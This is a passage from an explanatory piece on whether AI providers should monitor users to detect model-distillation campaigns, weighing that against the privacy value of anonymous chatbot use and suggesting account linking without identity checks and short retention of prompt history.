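The security case for monitoring is that some harms, such as large distillation campaigns, are visible only across many accounts or over a long period. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safety measures. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar argument about lost guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The argument is stronger for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into a network than for a better prose style, since copying style mainly threatens the developer's profits.

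Anonymous use also has value. People ask chatbots about illness, debt, sexuality and violent partners, and some would not ask if they had to show a passport first. A journalist's source or a dissident may be in danger if a government obtains the provider's records. Some honest people have no acceptable identity document. Monitoring can harm these users even if the provider never misuses its data, because they cannot be sure that it won't and may stop asking.

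Most of the responses in the table do not require a name, which limits the conflict between the two aims. A provider can link 500 accounts, slow them all down and ban them without learning who runs them. It could reserve identity checks for unusually dangerous capabilities or very high volumes, and let people have ordinary conversations without giving a name. Users would still not be fully anonymous, because a long history of prompts can reveal a great deal about a person. Deleting that history after a short period would protect them better than promising not to read it.
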